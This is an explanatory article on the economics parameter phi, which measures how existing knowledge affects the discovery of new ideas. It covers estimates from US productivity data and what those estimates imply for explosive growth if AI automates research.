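# Does existing knowledge make new ideas easier or harder to find? Estimates of the knowledge-returns parameter and what they imply for explosive growth

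## What the parameter measures

In economic models of long-run growth, the knowledge-returns parameter, φ (phi), is the percentage change in the flow of new knowledge when the stock of existing knowledge rises by 1% and research effort stays the same. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive if φ is positive and less productive if it is negative. Economists have published estimates from about -4 to above 1. Values in this range lead to very different growth forecasts, including that growth could become explosive once machines do the research.

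The models that contain φ start from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else's. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, illustrates this with computer chips. To double its output of chips, a firm can build a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers, but it does not have to invent the chip again. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas with machines it depends on the number per worker. A theory of growth thus needs an account of how the stock of ideas grows.

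### The idea production function

Most of the literature uses one equation for this:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

A is the knowledge stock. Nobody observes it directly, so economists instead use total factor productivity (TFP, output per combined unit of labour and capital), a count of patents, or a technical measure such as the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the new knowledge added per year. R is research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers or the spending on them, and δ is a constant that only sets the scale.

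The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, measures how the flow of new knowledge changes with the number of people doing research at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. Below 1, some of the added researchers find what others were about to find, which economists call stepping on toes. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow by only 41%. Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that λ could in principle exceed 1 if researchers complement one another.

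φ measures how past discoveries affect researchers' productivity, whereas λ captures the effect of other researchers working at the same time. Jones calls φ above 0 "standing on shoulders". For φ below 0, usually called "fishing out", he compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Both effects can operate at once, and φ measures only their net effect. Abdih and Joutz (2006) point out in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity* that the two cancel exactly when φ = 0.

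A enters the equation as a power, an assumption Jones makes for simplicity. This implies the same φ in 1900 as in 2000, so if the true value changed, a single estimate is some kind of average. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) warns that Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only on ideas from their own laboratories. An estimate that compares a country's productivity with its own researchers alone therefore leaves out everything the country learned from abroad.

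### Below 0, below 1, and 1 or more

Dividing the equation by A turns the flow of knowledge into a growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ R^λ A^(φ-1)

The exponent on A is now φ - 1, and this shift causes a good deal of confusion. "Ideas are getting harder to find" can mean that a researcher adds fewer units of knowledge per year than before, which requires φ below 0. It can also mean that a researcher adds a smaller percentage to the stock, which requires only φ below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, only the second statement is true, because old ideas help researchers find new ones, but not enough to keep the stock growing at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek describe existing technologies in this case as offering "diminishing marginal aid".

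The table shows what happens when A doubles while research effort stays fixed. Trammell and Korinek quote the value -2.1 from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), who estimated it for the United States.

| φ | New knowledge per year is multiplied by | The growth rate is multiplied by | Effort needed to restore the old growth rate (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2.1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 8.6 times |
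| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 times |

Suppose knowledge grows at 2% a year today and the number of researchers stays constant. At φ = 1, growth stays at 2% and knowledge doubles every 35 years. At φ = 0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years, by which time growth has fallen to 1.4%, and the second takes another 59. At φ = -2.1, the first doubling takes 122 years, by which time growth has fallen to 0.23%, and the second takes more than a thousand. Growth fades at both values below 1, but much faster at φ = -2.1.

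Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the starting point of this literature, had φ = 1 and λ = 1. The growth rate is then δR, so a constant number of researchers sustains constant exponential growth, and a subsidy that permanently raises their number permanently raises the growth rate. Economists call models with φ = 1 fully endogenous. In these models, growth accelerates as the number of researchers rises. Jones (1995) argued that this is inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries, where researcher numbers rose steeply but growth did not, and proposed a modified model with φ below 1.

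In Jones's version growth can stay constant only if research effort keeps rising fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. It is convenient here to write β = 1 - φ, the difficulty parameter. For growth to be constant, R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times A doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 gives r = 2 and φ = -2.1 gives r = 0.32. If research effort grew by 4% a year, knowledge would grow by 8% a year in the first case and 1.3% in the second. These models are called semi-endogenous because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population in the very long run, and population growth is set outside the model. Over shorter periods, the share of people who do research can also rise, and Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous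 versus Schumpeterian growth models*, stresses that the relation is with research effort, not population as such. In these models, a research subsidy raises growth temporarily and the level of income permanently, but it does not change the long-run growth rate.

Jones's argument doesn't rule out standing on shoulders. As Abdih and Joutz note, φ could be large and positive and still fit his evidence. Evidence against φ = 1 is therefore not evidence of fishing out, although people often read it that way.

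If research effort is fixed, growth falls towards zero when φ is even slightly below 1 and rises without limit when φ is even slightly above 1. (A φ below 1 does not by itself rule out explosive growth, since research effort may grow with technology.) In practice, small departures from 1 matter less. At φ = 0.95, a doubling of knowledge lowers growth from 2% to 1.93%, a change no economist could detect in a century of data. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, therefore grants that the predictions of fully endogenous models should be roughly right as long as φ is close to 1.

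### Why old ideas might help, and why they might not

The best-known argument that existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find is recombination. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the better varieties an agricultural research station breeds by crossing existing plants. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink and advances in metallurgy with a wine press. Each new idea can be paired with every earlier one, so the eleventh idea adds ten possible pairs and the twenty-first adds twenty. If a fixed share of pairs is valuable, each discovery gives researchers more useful combinations to find than the previous one did.

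But a pair becomes an idea only once somebody tries it out. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have replied that most of the combinations were surely like chicken ice cream. Weitzman himself concluded that growth is limited by the capacity to process ideas and hardly at all by the capacity to generate them. Jones observes that the combinatorics then has almost no effect on the growth rate, because there are far more possibilities than anyone can test. Recombination is a good reason to expect some positive effect on φ, but it does not establish the size of that effect.

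For fishing out there is a model that does give a number. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, pictures research as search: each researcher draws new production techniques at random from a probability distribution, and a draw is useful only if it beats the best technique so far. Suppose the distribution has a Pareto tail, so that the chance of a draw better than x is x^(-θ). The tail index θ says how rare excellent techniques are; the higher it is, the rarer. After N draws, the expected number of techniques better than x is N × x^(-θ). The best one lies roughly where this number equals 1, which gives

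A ≈ N^(1/θ)

If every researcher makes the same number of draws per year, N grows at a rate proportional to R. Differentiating A = N^(1/θ) then shows that dA/dt is proportional to R × N^(1/θ - 1), and since N = A^θ, this is R × A^(1-θ). Kortum's search process is thus an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 - θ, and the difficulty parameter β equals the tail index θ.

In the teaching note *Innovation as a search process*, the chance that a draw is an improvement falls as A^(-θ), but the average size of an improvement, in percentage terms, stays at 1/(θ - 1) however advanced technology already is. With θ = 2, each doubling of A cuts the success rate to a quarter, but a success still doubles productivity on average.

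That average exists only for θ above 1, the range in which φ is negative. For a fatter tail, with θ = 0.5, the formula gives φ = 0.5. Researchers are still drawing from the same fixed pool of ideas, and past ideas do not help them. φ is positive only because the rare successes are enormous when measured in units of A. A positive φ therefore does not prove that past ideas help researchers find new ones, as the usual term "standing on shoulders" implies.

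The distribution that researchers draw ideas from can also improve. The same note observes that researchers who search the same old distribution are failing to keep up with progress, and that in reality they learn to look among more advanced techniques. Suppose the lowest productivity that a draw can have rises as A^s, with s between 0 and 1. The chance of success then falls as A^(-θ(1-s)), and φ = 1 - θ(1 - s). If s = 1, this minimum rises in proportion to A, the success rate stops falling, constant effort produces a constant growth rate, and φ = 1. With θ = 2, φ is -1 when s = 0 (no learning), 0 when s = 0.5, and 0.5 when s = 0.75. Here θ measures how quickly success becomes less likely as A grows if researchers keep searching the same distribution, and s measures how much the distribution improves with A. Data on the growth of A can reveal only the product θ(1 - s).

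This derivation depends on the Pareto tail. With a thinner tail, such as that of the exponential distribution, the best of N draws grows only with the logarithm of N. No single φ describes that process, because the value becomes more and more negative as A rises, and productivity can't keep growing exponentially even if the number of researchers does. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* solves this problem by returning to Weitzman's combinatorial approach. If the draws are recipes, and each of m ingredients can be in a recipe or out of it, there are 2^m recipes. The logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m, so productivity grows exponentially as long as the number of ingredients whose recipes people have evaluated does.

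### Changing the units of knowledge

The fat-tailed pond is a symptom of something more general: the value of φ depends on how one measures A. Suppose one economist measures knowledge as A and another as B = A^k, with k a positive constant. B grows k times as fast as A. Its growth rate is therefore kδ R^λ A^(-β), and putting B^(1/k) in place of A gives

(dB/dt) / B = kδ R^λ B^(-β/k)

The second economist finds the same λ but a difficulty parameter of β/k. In terms of φ:

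1 - φ(B) = (1 - φ(A)) / k

If the first economist, using A, finds φ = -2.1, the second, using B = A^k, gets φ = 0 when k = 3.1 and φ = 0.69 when k = 10. With k = 10, they draw opposite conclusions from the same history: the first reports that existing knowledge makes new ideas much harder to find (severe "fishing out"), and the second that it makes them much easier to find (strong "standing on shoulders"). The sign of φ is therefore partly a matter of convention. But switching from A to B only divides 1 - φ by k, which is positive, so whether φ is below, equal to or above 1 doesn't depend on which measure is used.

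The comparisons in later sections, between patents and productivity or between computer chips and whole economies, depend on this result. Converting from one measure to another can change φ a lot. Abdih and Joutz estimate that doubling the United States patent stock raises TFP by only 10% in the long run. If that relationship is fixed, the patent stock grows as TFP raised to the power 7.3, and a φ of -2.1 for TFP becomes 0.57 for patents. But if a study of patents finds φ above 1, no such conversion can make it consistent with -2.1 for TFP, and the disagreement must come from the data, the period or the method.

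Economists who work with productivity can differ by a factor k in their estimates of β without noticing, because some models attach A to output as a whole, which makes it TFP, and others attach it to labour alone. With capital's share of income at about one third, labour-augmenting technology is TFP to the power 1.5. Jones puts β at about 3 for TFP in the United States, so φ is about -2. The same data give β = 2 and φ = -1 on the labour-augmenting measure.

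Growth data cannot determine which measure of knowledge is right. In Jones's 2004 handbook chapter, output equals A^σ times labour, where σ measures how much a given rise in knowledge adds to output. Long-run growth in income per person is σn/(1 - φ), where n is the population growth rate. Growth rates give the ratio σ/(1 - φ), but finding φ alone requires fixing σ, which amounts to choosing a unit for knowledge. The same problem affects r, the returns to research. Since r for B is k times r for A, any threshold for explosive growth stated in terms of r must also specify the measure.

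The boundary at φ = 1 stays in place when A is replaced by a power of A, but not when A is replaced by its logarithm. If A grows exponentially at constant effort, so that φ = 1, then log A rises by the same amount every year, and an economist who used log A as the knowledge stock would find φ = 0. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) discusses this choice for measures of efficiency, where it may be unclear whether a series X, its logarithm or its exponential should count as A. The paper's test is whether exponentially growing research inputs should eventually produce exponential growth in the measure. This test can distinguish X from log X but not from X², because if either X or X² grows exponentially, so does the other.

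## Which values of the parameter produce explosive growth

If research effort stays constant, growth fades when φ is below 1 and accelerates when φ is above 1, whichever power of A an economist uses to measure knowledge. But if machines do the research, better technology can supply more research effort, so growth can explode at values of φ below 1, even negative ones.

### Constant and steadily growing effort

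Take constant effort first. Let A = 1 at the start and let g be the growth rate at that moment, so that dA/dt = g A^φ. For any φ other than 1, integrating gives

A(t) = [1 - (φ - 1) g t]^(-1/(φ - 1))

If φ is above 1, the expression in square brackets falls to zero at t = 1/[(φ - 1) g], and A becomes infinite on that date. At φ = 1.5 and an initial growth rate of 2%, this takes 100 years. The first doubling takes 29 years and the second 21. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the century. At φ = 0.5 the expression in brackets grows instead, so A stays finite at every date and its growth rate falls toward zero.

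Economists do not take the infinity literally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. An explosive equation can therefore describe a period of accelerating growth, but it must fail before the date it gives for infinity.

Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n. The growth rate of knowledge then changes, in proportional terms, by

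λn - (1 - φ) × growth rate of A

per year. The first term is the push from additional researchers and the second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. For φ below 1 the two balance at the long-run rate of the semi-endogenous models, λn/(1 - φ), and growth settles there from above or below. If laboratories could add artificial researchers at 40% a year instead of 4%, growth at λ = 1 and φ = -2.1 would settle at 13% instead of 1.3%, which is ten times faster but still constant. An exponentially growing workforce, however fast it grows, does not produce an explosion at φ below 1. At φ = 1 the drag disappears and the growth rate rises by λn every year, although A remains finite at every date. Only above 1 does A again become infinite in finite time.

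### When technology supplies the researchers

For growth to explode at φ below 1, research effort must grow faster as technology improves. The simplest way to write this is R = A^η, where η is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%. Suppose AI software runs on a fixed number of chips and does all the research on its own improvement. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to run one artificial researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. With A measured as this efficiency, η = 1. Chan and colleagues also consider improvements that make each system more capable instead of cheaper to run. To get η = 1 in that case, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gains in capability, which they call potentially questionable.

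Putting A^η in place of R gives

dA/dt = δ A^(φ + λη)

This is the equation for constant effort with φ + λη in place of φ. Growth therefore explodes if φ + λη is above 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and fades if it is below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the two terms as feedback loops. Existing knowledge affects discovery directly, with strength φ, and also enlarges the research workforce, which then discovers more, with strength λη.

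The condition can also be written as λη > 1 - φ, or, since r = λ/(1 - φ), as

rη > 1

Each doubling of research effort eventually yields r doublings of knowledge, and each of those yields η doublings of research effort. If rη is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. When η = 1, the condition is r > 1, which is the most common form in the debate about AI research.

The table covers values of φ on both sides of the threshold. It assumes that λ = 0.5 and η = 1, which puts the threshold at φ = 0.5, and that knowledge is growing at 10% a year when machines take over the research. Each entry gives the level of knowledge as a multiple of its starting value, with the annual growth rate in brackets.

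| Years after the start | φ = 0.25 (r = 0.67) | φ = 0.5 (r = 1) | φ = 0.75 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 20 | 5.1 (6.7%) | 7.4 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| 30 | 9.4 (5.7%) | 20 (10%) | 256 (40%) |
| 36 | 13 (5.3%) | 37 (10%) | 10,000 (100%) |
| 40 | 16 (5%) | 55 (10%) | infinite |

The three paths are hard to tell apart for the first decade or so. The first doubling takes 6.4 years at φ = 0.75 and 7.6 years at φ = 0.25, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide.

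The explosion occurs after 1/[(φ + λη - 1) g] years, where g is the initial growth rate. For η = 1, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the term in round brackets as (1 - φ)(r - 1), which shows that the wait becomes very long as r approaches 1. With φ = 0.5, r = 1.1 and initial growth of 2%, the explosion is a thousand years away, so an r slightly above 1 need not mean an explosion within decades.

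Li and colleagues also replace the smooth equation with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. The threshold doesn't change, so an explosion is still certain for r above 1 and impossible otherwise. A delay has a larger effect, because in their models A never becomes infinite in finite time if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the research process. For r above 1, A's growth rate still rises without limit, since the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r during each delay.

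### Why the sign of φ does not settle the matter

The threshold for explosive growth is φ = 0 only when λη = 1, as it is with λ = 1 and η = 1. In that case, standing on shoulders leads to an explosion and fishing out prevents one. In the table above, past ideas help researchers in all three columns, but growth still fades in the first because the loss from duplication is larger than the gain from past ideas.

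Growth can also explode when φ is negative. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and 1 - φ = 1.01. This puts φ at -0.01, on the side of fishing out, but r is about 1.4 and their model still explodes. Explosive growth requires 1 - φ to be smaller than λη, which is possible with φ on either side of zero.

Changing the units of knowledge leads to the same conclusion. Measuring knowledge as B = A^k multiplies r by k and divides η by k, because a given gain in research effort now corresponds to k times the percentage gain in knowledge. The product rη stays the same, but the sign of φ can flip. The simpler test r > 1 is valid only if knowledge is measured so that doubling it doubles research effort. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, while the number of artificial researchers depends directly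 on how efficiently the models run.

Economists can often estimate r without estimating φ and λ separately. If knowledge and research effort have both grown at constant rates for long enough, r is the first rate divided by the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies this to AI research. The ratio shows which side of the threshold a technology is on, but not how fast its growth would accelerate. At r = 2, η = 1 and initial growth of 10%, the explosion comes after 40 years if 1 - φ is 0.25 and after 10 years if it is 1. The case with the lower φ explodes sooner because the same r then requires a larger λ, which makes progress respond more strongly to added researchers.

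### Several kinds of research and the wider economy

So far machines have done all the research on a single technology. In practice, they may do only part of it, and an AI system depends on chips and on money as well as on software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore model research sectors that raise one another's productivity, in an economy where higher output finances further research. For production and three kinds of research, the condition for explosive growth is

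f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A > 1

The letter f stands for the automated share of each activity: f_Y for the production of goods and services, f_S for software research, f_H for hardware research and f_A for general research, which raises TFP across the economy. More exactly, f_S is the percentage by which software research effort rises when the supply of AI labour rises by 1% and the number of people stays the same. The other shares are defined the same way. The three r terms are the returns to research in software, hardware and general technology, each equal to that sector's λ/(1 - φ).

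To see why the terms add up, think of AI labour as the number of chips, times the quality of the chips, times the quality of the software that runs on them. Now raise it by 1% and follow the long-run effects:

- Output rises by f_Y% and, if the economy invests a fixed share of it, so does the number of chips.
- Software research effort rises by f_S%, which improves software by r_S f_S%.
- Hardware research effort rises by f_H%, which improves chips by r_H f_H%.
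- General research effort rises by f_A%, which raises TFP by r_A f_A%. This raises output, and with it the number of chips, by the same percentage.

Because the number of chips, their quality and the software multiply each other, their percentage increases add. If the initial 1% increase feeds back as an increase of more than 1%, growth accelerates. The production term has no r because spending output on more chips raises output without any invention. In Cunningham and colleagues' general version for larger networks, growth explodes if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of feedback strengths exceeds 1.

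Suppose, for illustration, that machines do all software research at r_S = 0.8 and 10% of everything else, with r_H = 2 and r_A = 0.5. Growth from the software loop alone would die out, but the sum is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.15, which is above 1, so growth explodes. An r below 1 in one sector therefore doesn't rule out an explosion when other loops contribute. A simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, reaches infinity within six years after full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere.

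The effect of φ is easier to see in a simpler economy with only one kind of research, which Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) studied in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Capital does the automated work, and the condition for explosive growth reduces to f_Y + r_A f_A > 1. If capital's share of production is one third and capital does all the research, growth explodes when r_A is above two thirds, which with λ = 1 means φ above -0.5. Growth can therefore explode even if ideas get considerably harder to find in absolute terms, because growing output funds more machine researchers. At φ = -2.1, the sum is only 0.66 and growth fades.

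Growth can still explode at φ = -2.1 if machines also take over enough of production. If they do the same share of production and research, growth in this model explodes once that share passes 76%. The threshold is 83% at φ = -4, 50% at φ = 0 and 33% at φ = 0.5. A lower φ raises the threshold, but no value is low enough to rule out an explosion if production and research are both fully automated. The explosion may still take a long time, because factories and power stations take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback loops through the wider economy to be slower than the loop inside AI research.

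An explosion in AI software also does not have to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic output. If better algorithms keep raising the narrow capabilities but add less and less to the broad ones, software progress can accelerate without economic output accelerating.

Bottlenecks between tasks weaken all these loops. The formula holds the shares f constant, which assumes that abundant machine work can always make up for scarce human work to the same extent. If tasks are complements, those that only people can do limit total output, and additional AI labour contributes less and less. Tadepalli notes that this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed full automation, and calculates how much research an unlimited supply of AI labour could yield. If the elasticity of substitution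 between tasks is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the human researchers would achieve alone when 10% of tasks require people, and 400 times when 5% do. An explosion is therefore possible without full automation at any date, but the human share of tasks has to keep shrinking fast enough. If that share falls by μ% for every 1% rise in A, and the elasticity of substitution is κ (below 1), the loop within research must satisfy both λμ/(1 - κ) > 1 - φ and λη > 1 - φ. A lower φ makes both conditions harder to meet. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

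### Research that cannot run in parallel

Every condition above assumes that λ is the same at any level of research effort. If doubling the number of researchers from a thousand raises the pace of discovery by 40%, then doubling it from a billion does too. The economist Phil Trammell disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from the nonrivalry of ideas. A second factory can usefully repeat what the first does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

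Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double it within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In the standard equation, enough engineers could do it, even with λ well below 1. Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. Examples include a simulator that tests many factory layouts side by side and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits effective research effort.

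What follows depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of research inputs, the conventional result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

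Suppose λ, φ and η are fixed at 1, 0 and 2, so that research inputs grow as the square of the stock of knowledge, A. Suppose also that the amount of research that can usefully run at once grows as A^p, and that this limit starts to bind when knowledge is growing at 10% a year. If p is 2 or more, the limit never constrains research and the explosion comes after 10 years. If p is 1.5, it comes after 20 years. If p is 1, growth stays at 10% permanently, and if p is below 1, growth slows.

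Past data are little help in estimating p. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so historical estimates of λ come from a period when the limit on parallel work hardly mattered. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

AI researchers may be able to work in parallel better than people do, because new copies need no years of training and can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell accepts that the switch from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. There would still be a limit, because training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million agents would have to avoid duplicating one another's plans. Trammell thinks automated research will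 probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring one, and especially its date, from past growth rates alone.

If AI software has improved more slowly than the research inputs behind it have grown, self-improvement with fixed chips and people therefore does not explode in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, so that r is above 1, an explosion also requires parallelization technology to advance quickly enough, and hardly anyone has studied how quickly it does. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which additional agents stop helping. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how much the tools change that limit. The same objection does not apply to the production term f_Y, because a second factory can add output by repeating what the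 first one does.

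## United States productivity and the number of researchers

United States data on productivity and research effort go back to the 1930s. Since then, research effort has multiplied, while productivity growth has held steady or slowed. This rules out φ = 1 in Romer's original model. Estimating φ requires further assumptions, above all about how much researchers duplicate one another's work.

### More researchers without faster growth

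Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested Romer's prediction that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If the prediction were right, total factor productivity (TFP) growth would have risen about fivefold, but it showed no clear trend. In Japan the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while TFP growth fell.

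Growth in income per person had been steady for much longer. Extending the American trend from 1880-1929 forward predicts income in 1987 to within about 5%, with a slight overestimate. Jones acknowledges that such averages are imprecise. His 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880-1929 and 1950-1987 runs from -1.7 to +1.9 percentage points. Since growth was about 1.8% a year, it could have doubled, but the interval excludes anything like the fivefold rise that the simple model predicts.

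Ideas also cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit of analysis. Jones replies that adding up the researchers of France, Germany, Japan and the United States would not help, because the number of researchers rose steeply in all four countries and TFP growth rose in none of them.

The rejection of φ = 1 depends on λ. If φ = 1, growth is proportional to R^λ. At λ = 0.5, five times as many researchers should have multiplied growth by 2.2. At λ = 0.1, they would have raised it by only 17%, too little to detect in these data. Keeping φ = 1 therefore requires either accepting that additional researchers contribute almost nothing or changing the equation, for example by spreading researchers over a growing number of products (product dilution). Jones instead let φ fall below 1 in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). But steady growth with a growing research workforce is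 compatible with both φ = 0.9 and φ = -5, so comparing the trends alone does not give an estimate of φ.

### From research productivity to a value for φ

The most widely used value, about -2.1, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The earlier working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) sets out the calculation. It measures new knowledge by TFP growth, averaged over each decade from the 1930s on. To measure research effort, it starts with investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, which is mostly R&D but also covers software, books, music and films. It divides this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

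Research productivity is the TFP growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

To get from this decline to φ, set λ = 1. The idea production function then makes research productivity equal to δA^(-β), so it falls by β% whenever A rises by 1%. This gives

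β = annual decline in research productivity / annual growth of TFP

TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, and 5 divided by 1.5 is a little over 3. The working paper put β at 3.4. The published value is 3.1, which makes φ = -2.1. (The calculations below use TFP growth of 1.65% a year, the rate at which a 5.1% decline gives the published value.)

Nearly all of the 41-fold decline comes from growth in research effort. The slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2, so the debate over whether American productivity growth has slowed permanently matters little here. Without any slowdown, β would be 2.6 and φ would be -1.6, still well below zero.

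The choice of decades matters more. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of eight, or again about 5% a year. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell by a factor of only 1.7, or under 3% a year, because TFP growth recovered in the 1990s. If TFP grew over those two decades at 1.4% a year, its average since 1948, the same calculation gives a φ of about -0.9. Comparing only two decades makes the result sensitive to unusually high or low growth in either one. Erdil and colleagues advise against the method for another reason, which is that it applies an equation for a single moment to averages over many years. They estimate that the resulting error is only a few per cent in this case.

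The assumption that λ = 1 has a larger effect. Suppose instead that λ = 0.75. The 23-fold rise in research effort then counts as only a 10.5-fold rise, or 3.2% a year. Adding the 0.8% a year by which the TFP growth rate itself declined gives 4.0%, so β is 2.4 and φ is -1.4. For any λ,

β = (0.8 + 4.3λ) / 1.65

| λ | β | φ | r = λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | -2.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | -1.4 | 0.31 |
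| 0.5 | 1.8 | -0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | -0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises φ by 1.3 but barely changes r, the returns to research. φ is positive only when λ is below 0.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new knowledge by less than 15%. If research suffers less duplication than that, these figures imply fishing out, where existing knowledge makes new ideas harder to find, at least when knowledge is measured as TFP.

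### Estimating φ and λ together

λ need not be an assumption, since in principle the data can reveal it too. Erdil and colleagues tried this with the same American series for 1948 to 2014. They added random shocks to the idea production function and looked for the values of β and λ that made the observed path of TFP most likely. An ordinary regression would not work, because it needs the logarithm of the growth rate, and TFP fell between 1976 and 1983. A negative number has no logarithm.

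The best fit has β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82), which implies a φ of -4.4. The range within two standard errors of that estimate is about -9.4 to 0.6, which barely excludes φ = 1 and leaves the sign of φ uncertain. The same fit estimates r more precisely, at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 when λ is assumed to be above zero.

Sixty-six years of data might seem enough to do better. The trouble is that TFP and research effort rose together, and only years in which they moved differently can separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Over this period TFP grew by 1.41% a year on average and research effort by 5.15%. If both had grown at exactly these rates every year, growth would have stayed constant because the push from added researchers, 5.15λ, equalled the drag from rising difficulty, 1.41β. Any pair of values that satisfies this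 equation fits the data perfectly:

- λ = 0.5 and φ = -0.8
- λ = 1 and φ = -2.7
- λ = 1.33 and φ = -3.9

All three pairs have the same r of 0.27. An economist with a thousand years of such data could still not choose between them.

The actual series did not grow quite so smoothly, but their correlation is 0.974, so each leaves only about 5% (1 - 0.974²) of the variation in the other unexplained. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the number of observations, 67, by this share, which leaves the equivalent of about three for telling β and λ apart. The idea production function has three unknowns (β, λ and the constant δ), even before allowing for random shocks.

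Much of the gap between the φ estimates of -2.1 and -4.4 therefore comes from different values of λ, which the data can hardly distinguish, rather than from a disagreement about the American economy. The fit that gave -4.4 has a λ of 1.33. With λ = 1 and the same r of 0.245, it would have given a φ of -3.1, which is 1.3 higher.

The US data don't distinguish λ from zero at the usual 5% level. When Erdil and colleagues compared their fit with one in which research effort has no effect, the p-value was 0.13. They also simulated the fitted model 100 times and re-estimated it on each simulated history, and λ came out negative in six of them. Including those six runs raises the standard error of r to 17.4, because r is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The precise estimate of r therefore depends on assuming that more research effort, as measured here, raises productivity.

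The case against φ = 1 also depends on that assumption. If λ were zero, the growth in researcher numbers would not be evidence about φ, and only the mild slowdown in TFP growth would be left as evidence. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers has driven American productivity must have other reasons for believing it. One such reason is that new technology comes largely from research. Failing to reject λ = 0 is also weak evidence that λ is zero when there is so little independent variation, and the same kind of test does find an effect of research effort in computer chess. But the objection is fair against anyone who cites the American data as having established the effect of research on growth.

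A φ of -2.1 and a φ of -4.4 have similar implications for explosive growth, because the lower φ comes with a higher λ. Both values of r, 0.25 and 0.32, are far below the two thirds that r must exceed when capital does all the research but only a third of production. If machines instead do the same share of research as of production, that share must exceed 80% at r = 0.25 and 76% at r = 0.32.

### A test for a shared trend

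Two series that both rise for decades will be highly correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other, as the number of researchers and the number of televisions might be. Cointegration tests address this problem. To see what they can find here, take logarithms of the growth equation:

log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log R - β log A

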